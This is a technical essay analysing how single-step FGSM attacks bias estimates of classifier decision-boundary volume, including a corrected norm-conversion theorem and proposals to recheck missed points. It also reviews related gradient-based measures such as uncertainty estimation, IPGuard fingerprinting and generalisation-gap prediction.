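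That is a weak regularity, because noisy curves have many turning points. Peaks at 0.25 and 0.35 in the CIFAR-10 results imply measurements at intervals of 0.05, which probably means 11 dropout rates between 0 and 0.5. Eleven numbers in random order have three interior peaks and three interior dips on average. A random curve has about a 4% chance of dipping at all three rates where accuracy peaked. But a match with peaks instead of dips, or with TrainBvol instead of LAdvBvol, would also have counted, which raises the chance to as much as 18%.

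In the abstract, Burfitt and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for convolutional networks, boundary volume is "inversely proportional" to classification accuracy. Taken literally, this would mean that the volume falls by about 1% when accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, but they don't test any such relation. Even if the claim means only that volume falls as accuracy rises, it fits TrainBvol only approximately, because TrainBvol sometimes reaches its minimum before accuracy peaks. It doesn't fit LAdvBvol, which mostly rises with accuracy. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they describe a minimum of TrainBvol around the best accuracy.

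A small TrainBvol may also have a simpler cause, which is that the boundary is farther from the training images rather than smoother. If the boundary moves slightly away from them without changing shape, fewer sampled points fall within ε of it and TrainBvol drops. Networks whose training images are farther from the boundary could well be more accurate on new images, so a smaller TrainBvol would still accompany higher accuracy. Reporting the training images' distances from the boundary alongside the volume would show how much of the change in volume they explain.

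### Complexity, robustness and boundary thickness

A smaller boundary isn't always desirable. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, found that the best robust models have more complex boundaries than ordinarily trained ones. They measure complexity by the local geometry of neighbouring data points rather than by volume. They also prove that robust training requires a more complex boundary than accurate classification alone once the perturbations a model must withstand exceed a certain size. This makes sense if a robust boundary has to bend to stay far enough from every training point, where a less robust one could run straight. Someone who chose the network with the smaller boundary volume might therefore choose the less robust one.

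Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose a measurement that sounds similar but captures something else. Boundary thickness describes how gradually a network's confidence changes as an input moves from one class to another. Take two inputs $x_r$ and $x_s$ that the network assigns to classes $i$ and $j$, and let $g_{ij}$ be the softmax probability of $i$ minus that of $j$. The thickness is the average length of the part of the line between them on which $g_{ij}$ lies between two chosen values:

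$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\|_2 \int_0^1 1[\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta]\,dt\right]$$

Here $x(t)$ moves along the line as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and the bracket equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so the measured stretch starts at the boundary and ends where class $i$ leads by 75 percentage points.

For a two-class linear model with coefficients $w$, this gives a thickness of $1.95/\|w\|_2$ if the line is long enough to cover the whole stretch. Doubling the logits halves the thickness but doesn't move the boundary or change its true volume, so two networks with the same boundary can have very different thicknesses.

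Yang and colleagues found that networks with thicker boundaries tended to be more robust. On CIFAR-10, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the thinnest boundaries. Standard weight decay made the boundaries thicker, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels, made them thicker still. Resistance to blur, noise and other image corruptions improved in the same order. Among networks trained on adversarial examples, those with thicker boundaries had a smaller gap between their robustness on training images and on test images.

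Measured thickness also depends on an adversarial attack. Yang and colleagues choose $x_r$ from the training images and find $x_s$ with 20 steps of a Euclidean version of PGD. They average over 320 images, which requires 6,400 gradients, compared with 100,000 for one FGSM volume estimate. For a linear classifier, a poorly chosen direction crosses the boundary at a slant, which lengthens the measured stretch and makes the thickness too large. That direction makes a volume estimate too small, because FGSM may not reach the boundary within ε.

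## How missed points change the volume estimate

FGSM never counts a point that is too far from the boundary, as long as the code uses the network's own prediction as the label and doesn't clip. Each nearby point that it misses therefore lowers the volume estimate, with no opposite error to offset it.

### The size of the bias

Let $q$ be the true share of the sampled region that lies within ε of the boundary, and let $D$ be the detection rate. A random point adds to the count if it is near the boundary, which has probability $q$, and if FGSM then finds an adversarial example, which has probability $D$. The expected value of the estimate $\hat p$ is therefore

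$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = qD$$

If two networks both have a true share of 4%, and FGSM has a detection rate of 0.9 on the first and 0.7 on the second, their estimates will be about 3.6% and 2.8%. With 100,000 points, each estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.06 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.08. The gap of 0.8 points is ten times that, so an experimenter would confidently conclude that the second network's share is 22% smaller, when the two shares are equal.

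More samples make this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around $qD$ instead of $q$. With ten million points, the standard error for the second network falls to 0.005 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.79% to 2.81%, which is far from $q$.

If $D$ were the same for every network, the estimates would all be too low by the same factor, so the ranking of the networks and the ratios between their estimates would still be correct. Burfitt and colleagues only compare networks with each other, so a constant detection rate is enough for them, even if it is low.

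If $D$ varies between networks, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the second network has more boundary than the first, with a true share of 4.8%. Its estimate is $0.7 \times 4.8\% = 3.36\%$, which is still below the first network's 3.6%, by about three standard errors. In general, the network with more boundary gets the lower estimate whenever the ratio of its true share to the other's is smaller than the ratio of the other's detection rate to its own. With rates of 0.9 and 0.7, a network can have up to 28% more boundary and still appear to have less.

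Marro and Lombardi's results give a rough idea of how much $D$ might vary. On their nine MNIST networks, FGSM overestimated the exact distances by 44% on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between networks. For networks one standard deviation below and above that average, the average ratio of FGSM's distance to the exact one is 1.29 and 1.60. Under the assumptions used earlier, these ratios correspond to minimum detection rates of 78% and 62%. If the actual rates differed in the same proportion, one network could have up to 24% more boundary than another and still get a lower estimate. On CIFAR-10, the figure is 18%.

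These figures are probably too pessimistic for the dropout experiments. Marro and Lombardi's networks had three different architectures and three kinds of training, two of them adversarial, while Burfitt and colleagues compare networks that share an architecture. The distances in Marro and Lombardi's study are also mostly much longer than 0.003. But a smaller variation in $D$ could still matter if it is correlated with the dropout rate.

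### Dropout, training length and the detection rate

FGSM may detect more points in networks trained with more dropout. Burfitt and colleagues report that the effect of curvature, one cause of missed points, weakened as dropout increased. The numbers in the next table are invented to show how a rising detection rate could change the volume estimate.

| Dropout rate | True share | Detection rate | Expected estimate |
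|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00% | 0.70 | 2.80% |
| 0.1 | 3.60% | 0.74 | 2.66% |
| 0.2 | 3.30% | 0.78 | 2.57% |
| 0.3 | 3.10% | 0.82 | 2.54% |
| 0.4 | 3.00% | 0.86 | 2.58% |
| 0.5 | 2.95% | 0.90 | 2.66% |

The true share keeps falling as the dropout rate rises, but the estimate has a minimum at a rate of 0.3. Burfitt and colleagues found such a minimum for TrainBvol in several experiments, and it is their main evidence that boundary volume is related to accuracy. A rising detection rate could also make LAdvBvol rise with dropout even if the true volume stays the same.

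However, a rise in $D$ with dropout cannot explain why TrainBvol falls at low dropout rates, because the true volume would then have to fall even faster than the estimate. The initial fall is therefore more trustworthy than the rise that follows it. An increase in $D$ from 0.70 to 0.90 is also a lot to attribute to curvature at such small steps, since curvature causes fewer misses as ε shrinks.

Training length could have a larger effect, because longer training tends to scale up the logits, and the scale of the logits changes FGSM's direction when there are more than two classes. In the earlier example, the nearest rival had a gradient difference of $(3, -1, 2)$, and a third class, with 0.3 times that rival's probability, had a gradient difference of $(-1, 4, 1)$. The third class reversed the sign of the second coordinate, so FGSM needed a step 1.5 times as long as the true distance. Doubling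 all the logits doesn't move the boundary, but it lowers the ratio of the two probabilities from 0.3 to $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The weighted sum becomes proportional to $(2.91, -0.64, 2.09)$, all three signs are right, and FGSM crosses the boundary at the true distance. If every point along a stretch of boundary were like this one, doubling the logits would raise the detection rate there from two thirds to 100% and the volume estimate by half.

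Very large logits can lower the detection rate by saturating the softmax even at points within ε of the boundary, which makes FGSM lose part of the gradient. Longer training could therefore raise or lower the detection rate, depending on how steep the network has become.

In six of their eight experiments, Burfitt and colleagues trained the networks with more dropout for longer, so any effect of training length on $D$ would look like an effect of dropout. Averaging over ten networks with different starting weights at each dropout rate reduces random differences in $D$, but it doesn't separate the effect of dropout from that of training length.

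Comparing architectures would be even riskier, so anyone comparing a convolutional network with a fully connected one should first measure the detection rate on both.

### What a stable ordering rules out

Burfitt and colleagues trust FGSM here because the step is very short and because ten MNIST networks kept the same order at every ε tested.

The short step doesn't help with the wrong signs that a third class causes, because that error stays proportional to the distance.

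The stable order is good evidence that FGSM's detection rate doesn't fall quickly with $\varepsilon$ on some networks and slowly on others, because the networks' curves would then tend to cross. But the order would also be stable if each network had its own fixed detection rate. For example, if two networks have true shares of $16\varepsilon$ and $14\varepsilon$, and detection rates of 0.7 and 0.9, their estimates are $11.2\varepsilon$ and $12.6\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0003$ these are 0.34% and 0.38%, and at $\varepsilon = 0.003$ they are 3.4% and 3.8%. The network with the larger true share has the smaller estimate at every step size.

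Misses caused by a third class are the most likely to produce a fixed rate of this kind, because only they are independent of ε. Repeating the measurement with the margin loss instead of cross-entropy would be a useful check. It needs no extra gradients, and close to the boundary the highest-scoring rival is usually the class on the other side. If the order of the networks changed, third classes would be the likely reason.

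### Converting max-norm distances into Euclidean ones

Even an attack that missed nothing would leave another problem, because Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distances and FGSM works in the max norm. Burfitt and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem about a random hyperplane $U$ in $n$ dimensions and a point $x$ outside it. Their Theorem 5.1 gives the average ratio of the two distances as

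$$\text{average of } \frac{d_2}{d_\infty} = \frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The theorem also bounds the variance of the ratio by $(\pi - 2)/n$, so that in high dimensions the ratio would be almost constant.

An average of 0.80 is impossible because the ratio cannot be less than 1. The Euclidean length of a change is at least as large as its largest entry in absolute value, so the nearest boundary point in the Euclidean norm is no farther away when measured in the max norm, and another boundary point may be even closer in that norm.

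The formulas for a flat boundary give the correct ratio. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the general version: the distance to a hyperplane in any $p$-norm is $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the length of $w$ in the dual norm, the $q$-norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, which agrees with the lemma for this case in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018). The gap $|w \cdot x + b|$ cancels, and what remains is

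$$\frac{d_2}{d_\infty} = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

This ratio is 1 if $w$ has a single nonzero entry and $\sqrt n$ if all its entries have the same size. For a random direction it averages about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, which is 22 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 44 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

The proof is missing a factor of $\sqrt n$. Burfitt and colleagues set the max-norm distance from $x$ to the hyperplane to 1, move the hyperplane to the origin, and place $x$ at the vector whose entries all equal $1/\sqrt n$. That vector has a Euclidean length of 1, but its max norm is $1/\sqrt n$. They should have placed $x$ at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which is $\sqrt n$ times as far from the origin. This correction multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt n$ and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. Lines in the plane provide an easy check. The ratio ranges from 1 for a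 line parallel to an axis to $\sqrt 2$ for a diagonal line. Its average over all directions is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$, while the theorem gives 0.90.

Burfitt and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after the correction. For boundaries with random directions, max-norm and Euclidean distances differ by a nearly constant factor, so using one in place of the other does not affect comparisons. The ratio's average and standard deviation are both $\sqrt n$ times larger than in their proof, so its relative spread is unchanged. With the same correction, their variance calculation shows that the standard deviation is at most about 0.6 in any number of dimensions, which is 3% of an average of 22 and 1.4% of an average of 44. They also simulated 10,000 random directions in 3,000 dimensions and found practically no ratio more than 0.05 from the average, which corresponds to about 2.7 from an average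 of 44 after the correction.

The thickness of the layer does change. At $\varepsilon = 0.003$, the layer extends a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 to each side of an MNIST boundary and about 0.13 to each side of a CIFAR-10 boundary. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the theorem's factor of 0.80 would give 0.0024.

The first term of Weyl's formula is accurate only if the layer is thin compared with the boundary's radius of curvature. In the earlier example of a boundary that curves in only ten directions, the radius had to be at least 39 times the layer's half-thickness. That means a radius of at least 0.09 for a half-thickness of 0.0024, but about 2.6 for a half-thickness of 0.07. A random point in one of the MNIST sampling boxes is typically 3.2 from the centre, so at 0.07 the boundary would have to be close to flat across much of the box. It may well be, given the evidence that boundaries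 near images are flat in most directions. But judging the layer's thickness by the step size of 0.003 makes the condition look far easier to meet than it is.

### A weighted area

The corrected ratio depends on how evenly the length of $w$ is spread across its entries. A flat boundary is one whose direction changes little from place to place, and even a perfectly flat one can have any ratio between 1 and $\sqrt n$. This raises a question about real networks, whose boundaries don't have random directions, because Burfitt and colleagues cite flatness as a reason to apply their theorem to these networks.

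A general theorem gives the quantity that a max-norm layer measures. Take a small, flat patch of boundary with area $A$, and let $\nu$ be its unit normal, the vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The points within a max-norm distance ε of the patch extend $\varepsilon \sum_i |\nu_i|$ to each side of it in Euclidean distance, so they fill a volume of about $2\varepsilon A \sum_i |\nu_i|$. Adding up the patches and letting ε shrink gives

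$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{V_\infty(\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon} = \int_{\text{boundary}} \sum_i |\nu_i|\; dA$$

where $V_\infty(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of the max-norm layer. This is the boundary's area with each part weighted by the sum of the absolute entries of its normal.

Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012), in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*, proved a result of this kind for layers built from any bounded convex shape $C$ with the origin inside it, instead of the usual ball. The weight is the support function of $C$, $h_C(\nu) = \max_{y \in C} \nu \cdot y$, which is the farthest that $C$ extends in the direction $\nu$. For the max norm, $C$ is a cube, and the maximum is at the corner whose signs match those of $\nu$. Finding that corner is the same calculation that produces the FGSM step. The main condition for the result is that the ordinary Euclidean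 layer gives the correct area.

Fryš (2026), in *Anisotropic Minkowski Content for Countably $\mathcal{H}^k$-rectifiable Sets*, extended the formula to sets of lower dimension and proved it for every compact $k$-rectifiable set. A compact set is $k$-rectifiable if it is the image of a bounded piece of $k$-dimensional space under a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Inside a closed box, the boundary of a ReLU network is a finite collection of flat pieces, so the result covers it, along with its folds and the junctions where three classes meet. Burfitt and colleagues' argument relies on approximating the folded boundary by a smooth one, but for small ε this is unnecessary because the limit applies to the folded boundary directly.

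Neither of these papers is about classifiers. Applying the theorem to FGSM's volume estimate is a new inference from their results and does not appear in either paper or in the work of Burfitt and colleagues.

A square shows the effect of the weights. If its sides have length 1 and are parallel to the axes, every normal has a weight of 1 and the weighted perimeter is 4. Rotating it by 45 degrees raises each weight to $\sqrt 2$ and the weighted perimeter to 5.66, so a perfect max-norm attack would give a boundary estimate 41% larger for the same square.

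In high dimensions the weights can differ much more. If $k$ entries of the normal vector have equal size and the rest are zero, the weight is $\sqrt k$. An MNIST boundary that depends equally on all 784 pixels has a weight of 28. One that depends equally on only 196 pixels at any one place has a weight of 14, so it would give half the volume for the same area. If the entries instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values than a Gaussian, the weight is about 20, compared with 22 for Gaussian entries, and the estimate is 11% lower.

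A network with sparser gradients gets a lower volume estimate even if the attack never misses. Adversarial training in the max norm might well produce such networks, because it rewards moving the boundary farther away in that norm. For a given margin and gradient length, concentrating the gradient in fewer pixels does this. Burfitt and colleagues don't report how evenly the gradients are spread, so it is unknown whether dropout makes them sparser.

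The correction counts each point that FGSM flips as $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2} \,/ \sum_i |g_i|$ instead of 1, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit margin between the old class and the new one. Dividing the total by $2\varepsilon l$, where $l$ is the number of sampled points, estimates the plain area per unit of volume. This takes one extra backward pass per flipped point, so if FGSM flips 3,000 points out of 100,000, the correction adds 3% to the number of gradients.

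Another option is to use Euclidean steps from the start. Burfitt and colleagues mention Euclidean attacks but prefer FGSM for its efficiency. The Euclidean version of the fast gradient method, which divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, also needs only one gradient per point, so FGSM saves almost no computation over it. The Euclidean version would need an ε about 22 times as large on MNIST for the same layer.

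The Euclidean step can also be less sensitive to a third class. In the example where FGSM had one wrong sign and crossed the boundary at 1.5 times the true distance, the Euclidean step crosses at 1.06 times the true Euclidean distance. The gradient entry with the wrong sign is small, so a step proportional to the gradient hardly moves that coordinate, while FGSM moves it by the full ε. If every point near a boundary were like this, the Euclidean step would find 94% of the points in range and FGSM would find 67%. Tests on trained networks could show whether this advantage is typical.

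### Volumes that grow faster or slower than ε

For small ε, the true volume should be proportional to ε, so departures from a straight line might reveal the source of errors in the estimate. In Burfitt and colleagues' curves for ten MNIST networks, Bvol and LAdvBvol grow more slowly at larger ε, while TrainBvol at first grows faster than ε. The team attributes the slower growth to FGSM becoming less accurate and the faster growth to the curvature of the boundary. Both explanations are plausible, but other causes produce the same shapes.

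The effect of missed points on the volume estimate depends partly on where the boundary lies within the sampling boxes. In an MNIST box with a half-width of 0.2 and a flat boundary whose normal has entries of equal size, the sampled points' max-norm distances from the boundary vary by only about 0.004. Measured at right angles to the boundary, the points are therefore dense near the middle of the box and sparse farther out.

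- If the boundary passes through the centre, as in LAdvBvol, a perfect attack finds 19% of the points within 0.001 and 53% within 0.003. Proportional growth would give 57%. The curve flattens because the wider layer reaches into parts of the box with fewer points.
- If the boundary is 0.01 from the centre, as it might be for an image in TrainBvol, a perfect attack finds 1.1% of the points within 0.001 and 4.4% within 0.003. Proportional growth would give 3.2%. The curve steepens because the wider layer reaches towards the crowded middle of the box.

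The curves for both measurements can therefore bend even when the boundary is flat and the attack never misses, so the faster growth of TrainBvol doesn't establish that the boundary is curved. If Burfitt and colleagues used how strongly these curves bend to infer that dropout reduces curvature, the evidence for that claim is also weaker.

Overlap between layers also slows the growth in volume, and the corrected norm conversion makes overlap more likely. Suppose two parallel sheets of an MNIST boundary are 0.1 apart in Euclidean distance, the distance an image moves when one pixel changes by a tenth of its range. With a typical weight of 22, the sheets are only 0.0045 apart in the max norm. Their layers start to overlap at $\varepsilon \approx 0.0022$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.003$ their combined volume is 13% less than proportional growth would give.

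Curvature can make the volume grow faster or more slowly than ε, because the second coefficient in Weyl's formula adds up products of pairs of curvatures. A sphere bends the same way in every direction, so all the products are positive and the volume grows faster. A saddle bends up in one direction and down in another, so the product is negative and the volume grows more slowly.

A straight line doesn't guarantee that the volume estimate is accurate, either. Suppose that curvature makes the true volume at the upper end of the range 10% larger than proportional growth would give. If the detection rate falls from 0.95 to 0.86 over the same range, the two effects cancel and the measured curve looks straight.

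Further measurements would help separate these causes. Changing the half-width δ of the boxes alters the density of the sampled points but not the boundary, so a bend that comes from the boxes should change. To look for overlap, one can test each point with two steps of size ε, one along the gradient's signs and one in the opposite direction. If only one flat sheet is nearby, at most one of the steps can change the class, so points that change class both ways probably lie between two sheets. To find out whether the detection rate falls with ε, one has to re-examine the points that FGSM failed to flip.

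### Rechecking a sample of the failures

Running a stronger attack on every point would give up FGSM's advantage in speed, but running one on a small random sample of its failures is affordable. FGSM's successes need no checking because they are certain. Suppose that FGSM flips $h$ of $l$ points, and that a stronger attack with the same limit ε then flips $r$ of $m$ failures chosen at random. The corrected estimate is

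$$\hat q = \frac{h}{l} + \frac{l - h}{l} \cdot \frac{r}{m}$$

Suppose FGSM flips 3,000 of 100,000 points, and the stronger attack flips 20 (1%) of 2,000 points chosen at random from the remaining 97,000. This suggests that the stronger attack would flip about 970 of the 97,000. The volume estimate then rises from 3.00% to 3.97%, and FGSM's detection rate, judged against the stronger attack, is about 76%.

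The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 for the uncorrected one. Nearly all of the increase comes from having only 20 recovered points to scale up. The correction is still worthwhile, because the bias was about one point. If the recheck had found no points in 2,000 attempts, one could be 95% confident that the stronger attack would flip fewer than 0.15% of the failures, and so would add less than 0.15 points to the estimate.

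The two networks both have a true share of 4%, with detection rates of 0.9 and 0.7. If a perfect attack rechecked 2,000 failures from each network, it would find about 8 missed points for the first and 25 for the second. Both estimates would move to about 4%, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.25 percentage points, and the apparent difference of 0.8 percentage points would disappear.

An attack with 20 gradient steps needs 40,000 gradients for 2,000 points, which adds 40% to the 100,000 that FGSM uses. Running it on all 100,000 points would take two million gradients. The larger standard error matters less in a study with ten networks at each dropout rate, because averaging over the ten reduces an error of 0.22 percentage points to about 0.07.

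Rechecking a larger share of the failures with small logit margins can reduce the error further, because those points are more likely to be near the boundary. Suppose that 920 of the 970 missed points are among the 10,000 failures with the smallest margins. Rechecking 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 87,000, and scaling up each group separately, gives a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points for the same amount of work. The second group still needs some checks, because a network that is very steep in places can have a large margin close to its boundary.

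The best attack for the recheck is one that doesn't share FGSM's weaknesses. At very small ε, the main worry is wrong signs caused by a third class. DeepFool handles these well because it computes the distance to each rival class separately, and Marro and Lombardi found that it gave adequate results with very few calls to the network. A combination of attacks is safer. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the shortest distance found by DeepFool, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack was on average 2.5% too long, compared with 2.2% for all seven attacks. On MNIST, the best set of three was PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge, whose shortest distance was on average 4.7% too long, compared with 4.1% for all seven.

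Marro and Lombardi instead corrected distances by fitting a line that predicts the exact distance from the attack's distance. They fitted lines meant to have 1%, 50% or 99% of the exact distances below them, then tested these lines on images left out of the fit. The 50% lines were very accurate, but the 99% lines had as few as 90% of the distances below them on one adversarially trained MNIST network. This method has two drawbacks for a volume estimate. Most of the images used for the fit are much farther from the boundary than 0.003, and the method needs exact distances for each network. Rechecking failures measures the misses at the chosen ε and on the same kind of points as the estimate.

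The corrected estimate is still a lower bound on average, because the stronger attack can also miss points. It may be too high on a particular sample by chance, and the standard error reflects this sampling variation. For small networks, an exact solver could recheck the points instead, which would give an unbiased estimate of $q$ if it finishes on every point.

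## Other measurements that rely on a single gradient step

Researchers also use a single gradient to measure how close to linear a network is, flag predictions that may be wrong, recognise stolen copies of a network, and predict how well a network will do on new data. Missing a nearer boundary harms some of these measurements very little and others a lot.

### Linearity along the FGSM ray

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, tested a filter modelled on the retina, where electrical links called gap junctions smooth the signals of neighbouring cells. The filter processes each image before an ordinary network classifies it. To measure how linear the combined system is, they follow the FGSM ray and record how far the true class's logit falls:

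$$m(t) = f_y(x) - f_y(x + ts)$$

Here $s$ contains the signs of the gradient. They raise $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and note $\varepsilon^*$, the smallest step that changes the class. They then draw a straight line $n(t)$ from the origin to the curve's value at $2\varepsilon^*$ and add up the squared gaps between line and curve:

$$N = \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{2\varepsilon^*} \left(m(t) - n(t)\right)^2}$$

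A nearly linear network has an $N$ close to zero.

Because the ray itself is what they want to describe, a nearer boundary in another direction doesn't make the curve wrong. It matters only through $\varepsilon^*$, which determines how much of the curve counts. Suppose the logit falls by $at + bt^2$. The gap between line and curve is then $|b|\,t\,(2\varepsilon^* - t)$, and with a spacing of $h = 0.001$ the sum comes to

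$$N \approx \frac{|b|\,(2\varepsilon^*)^{5/2}}{\sqrt{30h}}$$

Doubling $\varepsilon^*$ multiplies $N$ by about 5.7, even if the curvature $b$ stays the same. A poor FGSM direction reaches the boundary at a larger $\varepsilon^*$, so it can make a network look more nonlinear. Averaging the squared gaps over the same range of $t$ for every network would avoid this.

A small $N$ doesn't show that FGSM's linear approximation is accurate, because the straight line joins two points on the curve and doesn't depend on the slope at the start. Suppose the logit falls at a rate of 2 until $t = 0.001$ and then at 20 until $t = 0.1$. The curve is never more than 0.02 from the straight line, but it falls by 1.98 in total, about ten times the 0.2 that the initial gradient predicts. The curve also leaves out the logits of rival classes, which affect the position of the boundary just as much.

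Yue and colleagues found that networks with the retinal filter were more nonlinear than networks with other defences, and took this as a reason for their robustness. However, they computed the FGSM direction without the filter, feeding the clean image straight to the network, and applied the filter only after taking the step, before reading off the logit. The ray therefore doesn't follow the gradient of the system they were measuring, which probably increases $\varepsilon^*$ and therefore $N$. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, FGSM and PGD succeeded again, and they concluded that the filter probably masks the true gradient. This masking may also explain some of the extra nonlinearity.

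### Uncertainty from steps in both directions

*Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation* (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2021) uses FGSM to flag predictions that a two-class network may have got wrong.

1. Compute the input gradient once, with the same label (class 0, say) for every point.
2. Move the point along the gradient's signs by about 20 evenly spaced amounts between $-\varepsilon_{\max}$ and $\varepsilon_{\max}$, and record the network's probabilities each time.
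3. Take the entropy of the average probabilities and subtract the average of the individual entropies. The result, called mutual information, is large if the outputs disagree with each other.

The arbitrary label doesn't matter here because, with two classes, changing it only reverses the gradient, and the method steps in both directions anyway.

Alarab and Prakoonwit state, without testing it, that FGSM moves a point towards the nearest decision boundary. The claim is true for a linear two-class model, but kinks and curvature can make it false even with two classes.

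*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* took the sign of one ImageNet classifier's gradient at an image and measured how far along that direction a second classifier's boundary was. The average distance was 39.6. Averaging the first classifier's gradients at 20 points on its own boundary reduced this to 21.2. The gradient at the image was therefore far from the best direction, but this is weak evidence about how well a network's gradient finds its own boundary, because the gradient came from a different network.

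If FGSM misses a nearby boundary, the outputs vary too little and the point looks more certain than it should. This is worse than making a point look too uncertain, because the method is supposed to prevent wrong predictions that look certain.

But mutual information doesn't measure distance to the boundary in the first place. Let $p$ be the probability of one class, $A$ the sum of the absolute entries of the logit difference's gradient, and $v$ the variance of the step sizes. For small steps, a second-order expansion gives

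$$\text{mutual information} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,A^2\,v$$

Two points on the boundary both have $p = 0.5$, but if one has ten times the slope of the other, its mutual information is 100 times as large. A point can also have high mutual information without changing class. Three outputs of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.92 have a mutual information of about 0.051, while outputs of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, which cross the boundary, have only 0.003.

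Alarab and Prakoonwit tested the method on Bitcoin transactions and Ethereum accounts, some of them fraudulent. They evaluated the uncertainty by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUC was 0.80 on the Bitcoin data, where none of the three other uncertainty methods exceeded 0.75. On the Ethereum data it was 0.88, again the highest.

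These results support the method more than its premise about the nearest boundary. The largest step on the Ethereum data was 0.00081 standard deviations of each feature. A step that small changes the logit difference by less than 1 unless $A$ exceeds about 1,200, or 44 for each of the 28 features. Unless the network was that steep, few points would have changed class, and the ranking would mostly reflect $p(1-p)A^2$. Repeating the experiment with random signs would show how much the gradient's direction contributes, and ranking the points by $p(1-p)$ alone would show whether the perturbation is needed.

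### Fingerprints from points near the boundary

A company that trains a network may want to prove that someone else's network is a copy. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) tests for this with a fingerprint, which consists of 100 inputs near the decision boundary and the classes that the original network gives them. If a suspect network gives the same classes for enough of these inputs, it is probably a copy.

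The inputs have to be close to the boundary, but not on it. If they were far from it, an independently trained network would often agree with the original, and its developer could be wrongly accused of theft. If they were on it, small changes such as further training or removing some weights would alter the copy's answers, and a thief could escape detection.

Cao and colleagues find suitable inputs by choosing two classes $i$ and $j$ and minimising

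$$\text{ReLU}(f_i(x) - f_j(x) + k) + \text{ReLU}\left(\max_{t \ne i,j} f_t(x) - f_i(x)\right)$$

This reaches zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$ and no other class is ahead of $i$. The constant $k$ controls how far past the boundary the input ends up. The formula has no term that keeps the input close to the starting image.

The IPGuard paper compares its method with fingerprints made by FGSM and other attacks. At each threshold on the number of matching answers, a fingerprint catches some share of the copies and clears some share of the independent networks. The score in the next table is the smaller of these two shares, averaged over all possible thresholds. A perfect fingerprint scores 1. The times are for generating 100 inputs.

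| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Time on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | under 1 second |
| FGSM | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 12 seconds |
| Repeated sign steps | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 48 seconds |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 34 hours |
| IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.1 hours |

FGSM did badly even though Cao and colleagues chose its best step size for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, one pruned copy gave the original's answer for 74% of the FGSM inputs, while an independently trained network with a different architecture did so for up to 78%, so no threshold can separate the two. With IPGuard, every copy matched the original on at least 71% of the inputs, and no independent network matched it on more than 9%.

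They attribute FGSM's weakness to its inputs lying far from the boundary, though they report no distances. Overshooting the boundary fits the CIFAR-10 result, where independent networks agreed with the original too often. Failing to cross it also fits, because an input that stays well inside its original class is easy for other networks to classify too. Both explanations fit the ImageNet result less well. Two pruned copies matched the original network on 1% or fewer of the FGSM inputs, so the original's answers must have been very fragile, which is unexpected far from a boundary.

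Overshooting is easy to repair. If FGSM has changed the class, bisection between its output and the original image finds a boundary point, and a small move past that point gives the desired gap. Cao and colleagues didn't include this repair in their comparison. The boundary point doesn't have to be the nearest one. On CIFAR-100, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved the starting inputs an average Euclidean distance of 0.64 and IPGuard moved them 1.29, yet both had a perfect score.

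### Predicting performance on new data

A network usually classifies its training images more accurately than new ones, and the difference in accuracy is called the generalisation gap. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, predict this gap from the distances between training images and the decision boundary. They estimate each distance $d(x)$ with the Euclidean formula for a flat boundary, using the logits and gradients of the correct class $i$ and the highest-scoring rival $j$. They apply the same formula at three hidden layers, treating each layer's output as the input. They then divide the distances at each layer by the spread of that layer's values and summarise them with five statistics. This gives 20 numbers, counting the input as a layer, and a linear model predicts the gap from their logarithms.

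When tested on networks left out of the fit, the model explained 90% of the variation in the gaps among 216 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, it explained 81% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on CIFAR-100.

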